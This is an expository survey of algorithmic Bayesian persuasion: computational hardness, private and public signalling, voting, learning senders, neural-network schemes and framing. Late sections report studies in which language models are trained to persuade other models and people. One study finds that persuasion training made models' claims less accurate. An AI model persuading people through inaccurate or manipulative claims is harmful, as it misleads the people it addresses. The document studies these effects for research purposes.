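When the sender cares about which receivers act together, it can't treat them entirely separately. Xu and Dughmi identify the problem that remains. Let f(S) be the sender's payoff when the set S of receivers acts, and suppose that an extra receiver never hurts the sender. They prove that the best private scheme can be computed in polynomial time for a given family of payoff functions if and only if a polynomial-time algorithm can do the following for every function in the family and any weights w_i, positive or negative:

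```
find the set S that maximises   f(S) + Σ(i in S) w_i
```

The weights come from the dual of the sender's linear program, a companion program with one variable for each constraint. If α_i is the variable for the constraint that keeps receiver i obedient, and u_i(θ) is what i gains by acting in state θ, then the weight is w_i = α_i·u_i(θ). In each state, the sender picks the set it would pick if it added α_i times each receiver i's payoff to its own.

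In the courtroom example, the judge's payoff has a weight of 1. Convicting an innocent defendant raises the prosecutor's payoff by 1 and lowers the judge's by 1, so the total change is zero and the prosecutor may choose either verdict. This is why the best scheme convicts some innocent defendants but not all. Convicting a guilty defendant raises the total by 2, so the scheme always does it.

To find the right prices, the sender can use the ellipsoid method, an algorithm that proposes prices and corrects them whenever they violate a dual constraint for some set of receivers. There are 2^n sets, but a sender who can find the best set for given weights can detect a violation without checking them all. The resulting scheme needs only on the order of n message profiles per state.

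Two broad kinds of payoff pass this test. A payoff is anonymous if it depends only on how many receivers act. The best set of k receivers is then the k with the largest weights, so for 1,000 receivers the sender sorts the weights and compares 1,001 sets. A payoff is supermodular if an extra receiver adds at least as much when more of the others act, as with a messaging service that is worth more to each user when more people join. Standard algorithms find the best set for supermodular payoffs too.

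These algorithms work through a list of the states, which can be too long to write down. In that case the sender can sample states as it would for a single receiver, but this slightly reduces its payoff and persuasiveness.

### Elections with private messages

A candidate's victory in a two-way race is an anonymous payoff, so the sender's problem is tractable with private messages. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) shows how much private messages can help in an example with seven voters. The candidate needs four votes, and three states are equally likely. Each state has a pair of voters who gain 1/2 by voting for the candidate in that state and lose 1 by doing so in the other two. The seventh voter gains from voting for the candidate in every state. A pair votes for the candidate only if its own state has a probability of at least 2/3. Only one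 state can be that likely at a time, so a public message can win at most three votes.

With private messages, the candidate always wins. In each state, the sender asks the three people who gain, and one of the other four picked at random, to vote for the candidate. A member of a pair who receives this request assigns probability 2/3 to the state being favourable. Their expected gain from voting for the candidate is exactly zero, and they comply.

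Castiglioni and colleagues compute the best private scheme with a linear program of modest size. Their method depends on knowing how often enough votes can coincide. Suppose that in some state the sender can ask each of three voters for their vote half the time, and the candidate needs two votes. The sender should never waste a request, so it asks each of the three possible pairs a quarter of the time and nobody otherwise. The candidate wins 75 percent of the time, whereas independent requests would win only 50 percent. In general, when the candidate needs k votes, the highest possible chance of winning is the smallest of the following values, or 1 if they are all larger:

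```
(sum of all the voters' probabilities except the m largest) / (k − m),   for m = 0, 1, ..., k − 1
```

The term for m allows for the fact that even the m most willing voters can supply only one vote each.

In plurality voting with more than two candidates, the sender also cares how the remaining votes are divided. Castiglioni and colleagues extend Xu and Dughmi's equivalence to receivers with many actions. The sender then has to assign voters to candidates so that its own candidate gets exactly k votes and every rival gets fewer. This is a network flow problem that a fast algorithm can solve for each k, and the sender can try every k.

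Castiglioni and Gatti show that private messages remain tractable when a candidate has to win a majority of districts. They also study messages that are shared within a district but may differ between districts, as with local newspapers. These are at least as hard to optimise as public messages, because a message shared across a single-district election is public. But an approximation scheme exists if voters overlook small losses and the candidate can carry a district with slightly fewer votes than a majority. Castiglioni and Gatti conclude that shared messages are hard to optimise mainly when the candidate can only just reach a majority, which suggests that hardness limits a campaign less when it has votes to spare. Their algorithm is impractical as written, because with all the tolerances at 0.1 it searches beliefs in steps of about 1/19,000.

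### Where private messages stay hard

Submodular payoffs, where extra receivers add less and less, are hard to optimise even with private messages. A company that wants influencers to promote its product has such a payoff if their followers overlap. Choosing the best group of influencers is then hard even if the company does not have to persuade any of them.

Xu and Dughmi cite a theorem by Yakov Babichenko and Siddharth Barman on these payoffs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best private scheme's value, even with only two states. Xu and Dughmi's own algorithm guarantees that share, less an arbitrarily small amount, for any number of states that the sender can list. Hardness may therefore reduce this sender's payoff by up to about 37 percent of the optimum.

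With two states, the sender can get at least 63 percent of the best private scheme's payoff without any search. It calculates how often it can tell each receiver to act and still be obeyed, then sends the recommendations independently at those maximum rates. It doesn't need to know its payoff function, provided that the function is submodular and never falls when more receivers act. In the example with nine identical receivers, at least one acts 69 percent of the time under this scheme, compared with 100 percent under the best private scheme and 20 percent under the best public one.

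With more states, a scheme that ignores the payoff function can fall far short of the optimum. Xu and Dughmi construct a family of problems with ten receivers and 101 states in which no such scheme can guarantee more than a tenth of the optimum.

When the sender's payoff is submodular, public messages can even be easier to optimise than private ones. If receivers overlook small losses and the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, Xu's approximation scheme gets as close to the best public scheme as the sender likes. Xu proves that under the same conditions private messages have no such approximation scheme unless P = NP, even with two states. A public message leaves everyone with the same belief, which largely determines who acts. With private messages, the sender has to choose among many more combinations of receivers who act.

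The best private scheme is always at least as good for the sender as the best public one, because the sender can send everyone the public message privately. A sender could compute a nearly optimal public scheme and a private scheme that achieves at least 63 percent of the private optimum, then use the better one.

### Few states

Xu notes that some senders have to speak publicly, either because their audience is too large to contact one by one or because sending different messages would seem unfair. For these senders, the hardness disappears when the number of states is small. Xu's exact method uses the receivers' boundaries to divide the space of beliefs into cells, and it needs only one belief per cell. If two messages lead to beliefs in the same cell, the sender can merge them, because the merged belief lies between the two and so stays in that cell.

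Suppose there are 1,000 receivers and five states. A belief then has four free probabilities, because all five add up to one. The largest number of cells that 1,000 boundaries can create in four dimensions is the number of ways to choose at most four of them:

```
1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 + 41,417,124,750 ≈ 4.2 × 10^10
```

There are about 10^301 sets of receivers, so nearly all of them can never be the set that acts.

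Xu's algorithm finds the cells by adding one boundary at a time and checking which existing cells it splits. For 1,000 receivers, it makes about 17 trillion checks. If each check takes 100,000 operations, the total is roughly 2 × 10^18. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would need two seconds, while a laptop that performs 10^16 a day would need more than five months. The sender then has to solve a linear program with about 200 billion unknowns, although the best scheme needs at most five messages. A large computer therefore gives the sender an advantage in this case.

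Grouping receivers makes the problem easier to solve than better hardware does. If the receivers fall into 20 groups, with the same payoffs within each group, and extra receivers never hurt the sender, then only 20 boundaries matter. These create at most 6,196 cells, however many receivers there are. A platform that sorts its users into market segments could solve this problem on a laptop, at least to the extent that the segments describe what users want.

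The method works for any payoff function, including ones that are intractable to maximise directly, because the sender only has to evaluate the function on the sets that can occur. Xu has to exclude some degenerate cases. Suppose two states are equally likely, and every receiver gains 1 by acting in one state and loses 1 by acting in the other. If the sender reveals nothing, every receiver is indifferent, so the sender can have any set of receivers act and must find the best one. Small random differences between the receivers' payoffs rule this out.

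Xu also applies the method to second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An auctioneer who knows more than the bidders about the item for sale, such as an advertising slot, can raise revenue by choosing what to announce. Finding the best announcements is NP-hard even with three bidders, but it takes polynomial time if the number of states is fixed.

### Options that are all alike

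A problem with a huge number of states can still be manageable if the states are built from interchangeable parts. Suppose an adviser recommends one of fifty stocks to a single investor, and each stock is independently low, moderate or high, with the same probabilities and payoffs for every stock. The adviser then has to solve for only three unknowns, the probabilities that the recommended stock is low, moderate or high.

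Since the stocks are interchangeable, the adviser loses nothing by treating them all alike. The investor then follows the recommendation as long as the recommended stock's expected short-term return is at least that of a stock picked at random. The only other limit is availability, because the adviser can't recommend a moderate stock when there is none. If each of n stocks has probability q of belonging to some set of types, the recommended stock belongs to that set with probability at most 1 − (1 − q)^n. The adviser can achieve any three probabilities that add up to one and satisfy these limits.

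With two stocks, the adviser can recommend a moderate one with probability at most 1 − (2/3)^2 = 5/9, which is the value of the best scheme in Dughmi and Xu's example. With fifty stocks, the adviser can recommend a moderate one in all but about two cases in a billion. Their polynomial-time result for identical, independent options covers any number of types and options, but it does not extend to options that differ.

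### Users who follow or ignore a platform

In the standard model, a receiver reconsiders every recommendation. Xu also studies receivers who choose once whether to always follow the sender's advice or ignore it. The motivation is software such as Google Maps or Yelp. People decide whether to use a navigation app by how well it serves them overall, and many then take its route without asking what each suggestion reveals about the traffic.

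Let λ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ and x_i(θ) the probability that the platform tells user i to act in that state. User i follows the platform if

```
Σθ λ(θ) x_i(θ) u_i(θ)  ≥  max( Σθ λ(θ) u_i(θ), 0 )
```

The left side is the average gain from following. The right side is the better of always acting and never acting, which are the only choices for someone who has learned nothing.

With two actions, this condition is the same as the one for obeying private messages. A receiver obeys a private "act" if following is at least as good as never acting, and obeys a private "don't act" if following is at least as good as always acting. If users can only follow the platform or ignore it, the platform can therefore publish all its recommendations and still earn as much as it would from the best private scheme. In the example with nine receivers, the one user told to act in the bad state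 could tell from the published list that the state is bad. A user committed to the platform still acts, because the losses in the bad state only cancel the gains in the good one.

Public persuasion is thus hard because receivers reconsider after each message. Xu shows that if they don't, the sender's problem is tractable under essentially the same condition as with private messages, so it is easy for anonymous and supermodular payoffs and NP-hard for submodular ones. Xu's version also covers payoffs that can fall when more receivers act.

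Real users probably fall somewhere between the two models. A driver may follow an app every day but overrule it when a suggestion looks absurd. When users have more than two actions, a platform can more easily persuade them to follow its advice in general than to obey each recommendation, so it may gain even more from users who never reconsider individual recommendations.

### Receivers who compare notes

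Xu points out that private persuasion assumes receivers do not share their messages. If they share everything before they act, the problem becomes public persuasion, and the sender loses both the tractability and the extra value. In the example with seven voters, the chance of winning falls from one to zero.

Sharing within small groups can be nearly as effective. If the nine identical receivers form groups whose members show one another their messages, a sender that knows the groups has to treat each group as a single receiver.

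| Who compares notes | Best chance that at least one receiver acts |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 percent |
| Three groups of three | 40 percent |
| All nine | 20 percent |

A sender who doesn't expect sharing and keeps using the original private scheme does worse still. In the bad state, only one receiver is told to act, and that receiver's group can see that the others were not, so nobody acts. The sender therefore succeeds only in the good state, which occurs 10 percent of the time. This protection doesn't depend on computational hardness, but it requires receivers to see one another's messages before they act.

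Information often flows in one direction, as when a manager can read what a supplier tells the staff. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) studies such hierarchies with two states, where some receivers see everything that certain others see. In one example, a supplier needs at least two of three managers to buy a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. The first manager buys if she believes the product is good with probability at least 1/2, and the other two require at least 2/3.

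If the messages are private, the supplier can always succeed. It tells the first manager nothing. If the product is good, it sends a favourable report to both of the other managers, and if the product is bad, it sends the report to only one of them, picked at random. This scheme fails if the first manager can read both managers' reports, because a single favourable report then reveals that the product is bad. The supplier's best chance of success in that case is 5/6. It falls to 3/4 if the second manager can also read the third's report, so that the three form a chain.

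Hierarchies can also make the computation hard again. For supermodular payoffs, where the computation is easy with private messages, Zabarnyi proves that there is no fully polynomial approximation scheme unless P = NP, even if the receivers form separate chains of three. For anonymous payoffs, the best signalling scheme can still be computed in polynomial time if the hierarchy consists of trees, as in a company where everyone has one boss. The computation becomes hard if two receivers can both read a third's messages and neither sees everything the other sees. Friends who share messages in overlapping circles are more like this case than like a tree.

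However, these proofs concern very small differences in the sender's payoff. In the result for overlapping hierarchies, the sender's best payoff is 3/4 in one case and may be only 1/(2l²k²) lower in the other, where l and k describe the size of the problem. With l = 100 and k = 50, the difference is 0.00000002. For chains of three built from a graph with 100 vertices, it is less than a billionth of the payoff. The theorems do not rule out fast algorithms that come within one percent of the optimum. For supermodular payoffs, Zabarnyi gives a fast algorithm that guarantees a third of the optimum for chains of three, and a smaller share for deeper hierarchies.

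As far as these theorems go, computational hardness therefore does little to limit a platform whose users share messages through such networks. The platform loses more from the sharing itself. In the chain, sharing lowers the supplier's chance of success from 1 to 3/4, even though the best scheme there is simple. The supplier sends all three managers the same favourable report whenever the product is good and half the time when it is bad.

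## Senders that learn instead of solving

Most persuasion algorithms assume that the sender knows what the receivers believe and want. Real senders often don't, and many never calculate an optimal scheme. A platform can instead try a message, watch what people do and adjust. If senders that learn this way come close to the optimal value, premise 3 of the protection argument fails for them too.

Theorists measure the shortfall of a learned sender by its regret:

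```
regret after T rounds = T × (optimal value) − (sender's expected total payoff)
```

A prosecutor with an optimal value of 2/3 can expect 200 convictions in 300 cases. If the prosecutor has to learn along the way and expects only 180, the regret is 20. Whether the average loss per case shrinks over time depends on how fast regret grows with the number of cases, T. If regret is proportional to T, the average loss stays the same, but if regret is √T, it falls to 0.01 convictions per case after 10,000 cases and 0.001 after a million.

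### Finding out what a receiver believes

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a sender who deals repeatedly with one receiver without knowing the receiver's prior belief. Their example is a company that sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text processed. The company can judge how likely the model is to handle a request, and it always wants the customer to continue. How much it can hide without losing the customer depends on how optimistic the customer is initially.

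Li and Lin point out that if the company treats the customer's belief as random, finding the scheme that does best on average is generally intractable. Their sender runs experiments instead. In the courtroom, suppose the prosecutor knows that a third of defendants are guilty, while the judge believes that only 30 percent are. The prosecutor doesn't know the judge's exact belief, only that the judge considers innocence more likely than guilt.

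The prosecutor reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for some share of the innocent. The judge convicts after such a report if that share is no larger than the judge's prior odds of guilt, which are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Each verdict therefore tells the prosecutor whether the odds are above or below the share being tested, and the prosecutor can halve the range every time:

| Share of innocent reported "guilty" | Verdict after "guilty" | Range left for the judge's odds |
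|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Acquit | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/4 | Convict | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3/8 | Convict | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 7/16 | Acquit | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

After four verdicts, the prosecutor knows that the judge's belief lies between 27 and 30.4 percent, and after ten verdicts the range is less than a tenth of a percentage point wide. When there are more than two states, the sender picks two, finds the receiver's odds between them using a message that it sends only in those two states, and repeats this for other pairs.

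A judge who realizes that the prosecutor is learning from the verdicts could exploit this. Acquitting at the second step would make the judge seem harder to convince, so the prosecutor would then report fewer innocent defendants as guilty. The judge would benefit because later reports would be more reliable.

Li and Lin discourage the judge from giving misleading verdicts by delaying the prosecutor's response. After recording a verdict, the prosecutor keeps the same reporting rule for m more cases and ignores the verdicts in them. If the judge values each case at γ times the one before, where γ is less than 1, misleading the prosecutor can gain the judge at most γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.05 for a delay of 50 cases and 0.0002 for a delay of 100, on a scale where a just verdict is worth 1. A judge who is almost indifferent between the verdicts may still give a misleading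 one, but only when the share being tested is very close to the judge's true odds, so it barely affects the estimate.

Once the sender has an estimate, it solves the usual linear program and then reveals slightly more than the solution requires. Without this margin, a judge slightly more sceptical than estimated would acquit everyone.

The number of search steps and the length of each delay both grow with log T, so total regret is of order log² T. Estimating a probability from random samples would lead to regret of at least order √T. Li and Lin get the same log² T rate against a tougher benchmark, in which the sender knows the receiver's belief and can also threaten to withhold all information permanently after one act of disobedience.

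The constants are large, however. For the courtroom, with γ = 0.9 and a judge whose belief is known to be between 30 and 70 percent, the explicit bound is about 48,000 lost convictions in a million cases, or just under 5 percent. For 10,000 cases, the bound exceeds 10,000, so it guarantees nothing. In practice the search would be much quicker, since ten steps with delays of 100 cases take little more than 1,000 cases.

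Patience protects the receiver here. Li and Lin prove that no algorithm can keep regret from growing in proportion to T if the receiver values future rounds as much as the present one. A less patient receiver still slows the sender down. If γ is 0.999 instead of 0.9, which may be more realistic for a customer who makes many requests a day, the delay that limits the gain to 0.0002 rises from about 100 rounds to about 15,000. A platform with many similar users can avoid this delay by learning from people who each use it only once, because they have no reason to mislead it.

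### Customers who also read reviews

Learning becomes harder when receivers have information of their own. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, Vurankaya and Topcu (2026) consider a marketing platform whose customers also check a review site before deciding whether to buy. The platform knows each product's quality and sees each decision, but does not see the reviews.

Suppose a product is good or bad, and a customer buys if it seems at least as likely to be good as bad. Good products get a favourable review 60 percent of the time, a mixed one 30 percent and an unfavourable one 10 percent. For bad products the figures are 10, 30 and 60 percent. A customer who starts out fairly doubtful will buy only after a favourable review, while a confident one will buy whatever the review says. As the platform's messages make customers more confident, purchases therefore rise in steps:

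| Chance that the product is good, going by the platform's message alone | Good products bought | Bad products bought |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 14 to 50 percent | 60 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 to 86 percent | 90 percent | 40 percent |
| Above 86 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

The height of each step shows how common one type of review is, and the step's position shows how much that type of review changes people's minds. The platform can find the steps by binary search. With more states, the reviews may divide the space of beliefs into exponentially many regions, but the platform only has to search along one line through that space, and each type of review causes at most one step along that line.

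Vurankaya and Topcu prove that the platform's regret grows like T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that the number of experiments is polynomial in the number of states and review types. If the constants are set to one and the states are equally likely, their bound becomes nontrivial after about 7,000 customers for two states and three review types, and after 100 billion for ten states and ten review types.

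The platform must then compute a scheme from what it has learned. The paper's method takes about 2^(states × review types) steps. That is 64 in the small example, but about 10^30 with ten states and ten review types, which exceeds a budget of 10^26 operations. Such a sender could have all the data it needs and still be unable to compute the best scheme.

That figure overstates the difficulty, because the sender can merge any two messages that lead customers to buy after the same reviews. Ten review types allow only 1,024 such patterns, and a linear program with one message per pattern has about 10,000 unknowns, which a laptop can handle. But with a hundred states and a hundred review types, there could be 10^30 patterns. Whether a fast algorithm exists is an open question. The known hardness proof for senders in this position requires receivers with many actions, and these customers have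 only two.

### Neural networks and certificates

A sender who can't solve its problem exactly can train a neural network to look for a good scheme. A good way to test this approach is to use problems whose answers theorists already know. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes, 2023) reports such a test for companies that sell information. Such a seller cares only about what the buyer pays, not what the buyer does. It offers a menu of signaling schemes, each with its own price.

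In the simplest case, a buyer earns 1 by matching an action to one of two states and believes in the first state with a probability drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Full information is worth the buyer's chance of being wrong without it, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1/2, the value for a buyer who is completely unsure. The seller earns most by charging 0.25, which half the buyers pay, for an average revenue of 0.125. The network started with 1,000 menu options, adjusted them step by step to raise revenue, and ended with one, full information at 0.25. In a second case, where the best menu has two options, it also matched the optimal revenue of 0.167. Each run took about twelve minutes on one graphics processor.

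With two competing buyers, the networks often earned more than the theoretical optimum, by up to about 5 percent, because they enforced the buyers' incentives only approximately. Ravindranath and colleagues estimate that a buyer could gain less than 0.001 by lying or ignoring advice, but this is not a guarantee because their search may miss the best lie. Results also varied between runs. In one case the optimum was 0.422, while five runs averaged 0.383 with a standard deviation of 0.117.

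Nobody knew the best design under a strict version of the incentive constraints until Ravindranath and colleagues looked at the designs the networks had learned for that case, guessed the rule behind them and proved it optimal. If the two buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a rival's correct choice lowers a buyer's payoff by half of that buyer's own value, the rule gives the first buyer full information when that buyer's value is at least 0.25 plus half the rival's value.

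*Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied neural networks to a problem whose optimum is unknown and provably hard to find. Several senders try to influence one receiver, as when Uber and Lyft compete for a driver who works for both. Each possible message from Lyft leaves the driver with a different belief, so Uber has to choose a scheme that works for all of those beliefs at once. The paper uses the similarity between this problem and addressing a crowd to prove that a sender's best reply is NP-hard to compute, even with two senders and an error of 1/n^6 for n states. Finding an equilibrium can also be hard, but one is often easy to find. In that equilibrium, the senders together reveal everything the driver needs to know, and no sender can undo this alone. It is ideal for the driver but may be poor for the senders.

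To look for something better, Hossain and colleagues trained networks on random combinations of schemes to predict each sender's payoff. They then adjusted the schemes in whichever direction the networks predicted would help. A small change in a scheme can switch the receiver's action and make the payoff jump. Ordinary networks handle this badly because their predictions change smoothly, so they designed a network that can represent jumps. They tested it on 1,250 random games with two or four senders and between two and ten states, messages and actions. On average, the senders did better under the outcomes it found than under full revelation or the outcomes found by two existing types of network.

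In a simulated market where seven firms advertise to one consumer, the firms' combined payoff equals the chance that the consumer buys something. That chance was 70 percent with the new network, compared with 60 and 50 percent with the other two. The new network also had a higher average combined payoff in a simulation of Uber and Lyft, at 4.3 compared with 3.8 and 3.2, but those averages are uncertain by almost 0.9 either way.

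These outcomes are only locally stable. The researchers checked random changes of at most 0.005 in any probability and found none that would benefit a sender, but a larger change might. Nobody can check every possibility, because a sender's payoff function in the largest two-sender games has up to 10^400 separate pieces, by the paper's rough estimate.

The networks don't provide a certificate of optimality, which is a proof that no scheme does better. A linear program does, because its dual solution gives an upper bound on the sender's payoff. A sender can benefit from a scheme without a certificate, as long as it can measure the scheme's payoff.

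A certificate matters more when the search fails. In the elections built from logical formulas, the candidate can win either always or never. A campaign whose network finds no winning message can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it. If P ≠ NP, any fast search must sometimes miss a winning message. Benchmarks made of small random games show that premise 3 fails in many ordinary cases, but they don't show that it fails in the hard ones or how often a real campaign's search would miss a winning message.

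### Framing

So far the receivers have changed their beliefs only by Bayes' rule. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing, a message that doesn't depend on the state but still affects what people believe. In the paper's example, a clothing brand chooses one slogan for a whole product line, then uses the discount on each item as a signal of its quality. The paper cites experiments in which people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game".

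A small shift in belief can have a large effect. Suppose the prosecutor is committed to reporting "guilty" for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones, but the judge thinks the share of guilty defendants is 33 percent instead of a third. After a "guilty" report, the judge puts the chance of guilt at 49.6 percent and acquits. If the prosecutor's choice of words raises the judge's prior belief by a third of a percentage point, the conviction rate rises from zero to 67 percent.

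A prosecutor who can adjust the reporting rule as well does even better. The table assumes that a third of defendants are in fact guilty:

| Judge's belief after framing | Share of innocent reported "guilty" | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3 percent | 1/2 | 67 percent |
| 40 percent | 2/3 | 78 percent |
| 50 percent | All | 100 percent |

The optimal value of 2/3 is therefore an upper limit only if the prosecutor can't change the judge's prior. A sender that uses framing may do much worse than its own best strategy and still do better than the best scheme in the standard model.

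If the signaling scheme is fixed, Dütting and colleagues prove that unless P = NP there is no fully polynomial additive approximation scheme for the best framing, even if the sender can induce any belief. Choosing the framing and the scheme together is easier. A quasi-polynomial algorithm can then get as close to the optimum as desired if receivers tolerate small losses. With joint choice, the sender's best payoff also changes smoothly with the receiver's belief, so a small error in predicting the effect of a slogan reduces the sender's payoff only slightly.

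A sender with a list of slogans has an easier task still, because it can solve one linear program for each and pick the best. The hard part is thinking of good slogans and predicting what people will believe after reading them, and Dütting and colleagues give both tasks to language models. In a case study based on the clothing example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 estimate beliefs and propose improved slogans, while a conventional solver finds the best signaling scheme for each slogan. The method can only be as good as the belief estimates, and the researchers describe their tests of those estimates as preliminary.

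### Language models as senders

A language model can also do the persuading itself. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had models argue for 475 claims drawn from four collections of human debates and arguments. The receivers were other language models, which stated their position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The gain is the number of points the receiver moved towards the claim. Cheng and You tested every sender both with a single message and with three rounds of messages.

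The researchers also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples. It received a reward when the receiver moved in the right direction, and the receiver during training was always Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average gains, with the results of the more successful of two similar training methods where they differ noticeably:

| Sender | Receiver | One message | Three rounds |
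|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | Mistral-7B | 1.45 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Training made the small model more persuasive, and some of the improvement carried over to a receiver not used in training. Against Mistral-7B, the trained model almost matched the far larger DeepSeek-R1. But the choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. With a single message, the untrained small model moved Mistral-7B five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. A sender facing an easily swayed receiver gains little from persuading well, let alone optimally.

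All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the gains are weak evidence of what current models can do. The gains also don't show how close any model came to the best possible result. Cheng and You define an optimal gain in theory, but their main results compare the models only with one another.

Even if someone calculated that optimum, a sender might be able to exceed it. In the standard model the receiver knows the sender's scheme, so its beliefs must average to the prior. These receivers see a message but not the rule that produced it. A judge might then take every "guilty" report at face value, in which case a prosecutor who always reported "guilty" would win every case instead of two thirds of them. This strategy requires no computation, like the mechanic's lie about the used car.

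It is also unclear how well language models stand in for people. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations, and the reviewers found that the receiver's changes of position were generally reasonable in direction and size. But the review covered only one receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, and nobody tried to persuade the reviewers themselves. Cheng and You also cite earlier research in which a model's ratings of how persuasive arguments were did not match human judgments well.

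### Trials on people

Experiments with human participants avoid that problem. One of the largest such studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025. In three experiments, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, people who initially disagreed moved about 25 points on a 100-point scale.

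Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more so. Both helped more than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual. The successful methods worked largely by having the model present many facts and pieces of evidence, but they also made its claims less accurate.

These models changed people's minds without computing an optimal scheme, which is evidence that intractability alone will not keep receivers safe. The results do not settle premise 3, which is about how much a sender loses by missing the optimum. To calculate the optimum, the researchers would have needed to know each participant's beliefs and goals and the effect of every possible conversation. Without that calculation, we can't tell whether a shift of 25 points is most of what is achievable or only a small part of it.

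The gains from training give a partial answer. If training raised a model's effect by 51 percent, the model had achieved at most two thirds of what was possible before training. That shortfall came from a lack of suitable training, and the researchers removed at least part of it without solving any hard problem.

Because accuracy dropped, part of the effect the trial measured may have come from false claims, which the standard persuasion model leaves out.

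## Whether the sender's loss is the receiver's gain

Premise 4 of the protection argument is that the receiver gains what the sender loses by missing the best scheme. In the courtroom example, this holds for only some of the sender's mistakes. As before, a third of defendants are guilty, and the judge's expected payoff is the chance of a correct verdict.

| What the prosecutor does | Conviction rate | Chance of a correct verdict |
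|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0 | 2/3 |
| Reveals everything | 1/3 | 1 |
| Reports "guilty" for the guilty and a quarter of the innocent | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Reports "guilty" for the guilty and half of the innocent (the best scheme) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reports "guilty" for the guilty and three quarters of the innocent | 0 | 2/3 |

Compared with using the best scheme for the prosecutor, a prosecutor who is too cautious and reports only a quarter of the innocent as guilty loses convictions in a sixth of all cases, and the judge decides an extra sixth of cases correctly. If the prosecutor reports three quarters of the innocent as guilty, the chance of guilt after a "guilty" report is only 40 percent, so the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor loses every conviction, and the judge does no better than under the prosecutor's best scheme.

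The prosecutor's loss equals the judge's gain as long as the judge convicts every guilty defendant, because the prosecutor loses a conviction and the judge gains a correct verdict each time an innocent defendant goes free. But suppose a careless prosecutor reports "guilty" for 60 percent of the guilty and 30 percent of the innocent. The chance of guilt after such a report is still one half, so the judge convicts. The conviction rate falls from 67 to 40 percent, but the judge is still right two thirds of the time.

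### Why a Bayesian receiver never does worse than in silence

In every row of the table, the judge is right at least two thirds of the time, which is what the judge achieves with no information. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, recall the classical reason, which is that a receiver can always ignore the message and take the default action, the one that is best without information. Let p(m) be the probability of message m, r(a) the receiver's payoff from action a, and a₀ the default action:

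```
Σm p(m) · max_a E[r(a) | m]  ≥  Σm p(m) · E[r(a₀) | m]  =  E[r(a₀)]
```

The inequality holds because the best action after a message is at least as good as the default action, and the equality holds because the posteriors average to the prior. This lower bound applies to every scheme, however the sender found it, so a single Bayesian receiver with a correct prior does at least as well on average as under silence, even if computational hardness doesn't limit the sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be the reason.

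However, even free information can leave a receiver worse off if they have to act on it. This can happen to the decision-makers in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), who have a set of plausible priors and judge each policy by its lowest expected payoff across them.

Reading the message must also take no effort. If the effort of studying a report offsets 2 percent of the value of a correct verdict, the prosecutor's best scheme leaves the judge slightly below the floor, so the judge would rather not read the report. To get it read, the prosecutor can report at most 47 percent of the innocent as guilty, which lowers the conviction rate to 65 percent. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) studies a sender who reveals information gradually to a receiver for whom listening takes effort. The sender has to promise more information than in the standard optimum, but the extra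 amount can shrink towards zero as listening becomes easier.

### Harm compared with what

Silence is never better for such a receiver, so harm from persuasion has to be measured against fuller disclosure. Under the sender's best scheme, the judge gets a third of the verdicts wrong, all of which would have been right under full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a similar loss for customers of a car dealer. The dealer's best strategy is to tell some customers frankly that a car is not for them, which makes the others just confident enough to buy. On average, the customers are no better off than if the dealer had told them nothing, and the dealer takes all the surplus that the information creates.

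Full disclosure is a demanding standard because there may be nobody willing or obliged to provide it. A third possible baseline is what the receiver would have learned from other sources without this sender. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that an additional sender can leave a receiver worse off when disclosing verifiable information is costly to senders. Each sender may reveal less because the other reveals more, so the receiver could learn more from one if the other were silent.

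### What receivers get from senders who fall short

Few published results address whether the sender's loss is the receiver's gain. Theorists who design persuasion algorithms usually guarantee the sender's payoff and the scheme's persuasiveness. Exact persuasiveness guarantees the receiver only the payoff it would get if the sender said nothing. But the examples from earlier sections are simple enough to calculate.

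In one example, a prosecutor doesn't know how many defendants are guilty and uses Dughmi and Xu's sampling algorithm with nine old cases. The algorithm's error lowers the judge's conviction rate from 67 to 65 percent and raises the share of correct verdicts from 67 to 69 percent, so the judge benefits slightly from the prosecutor's loss.

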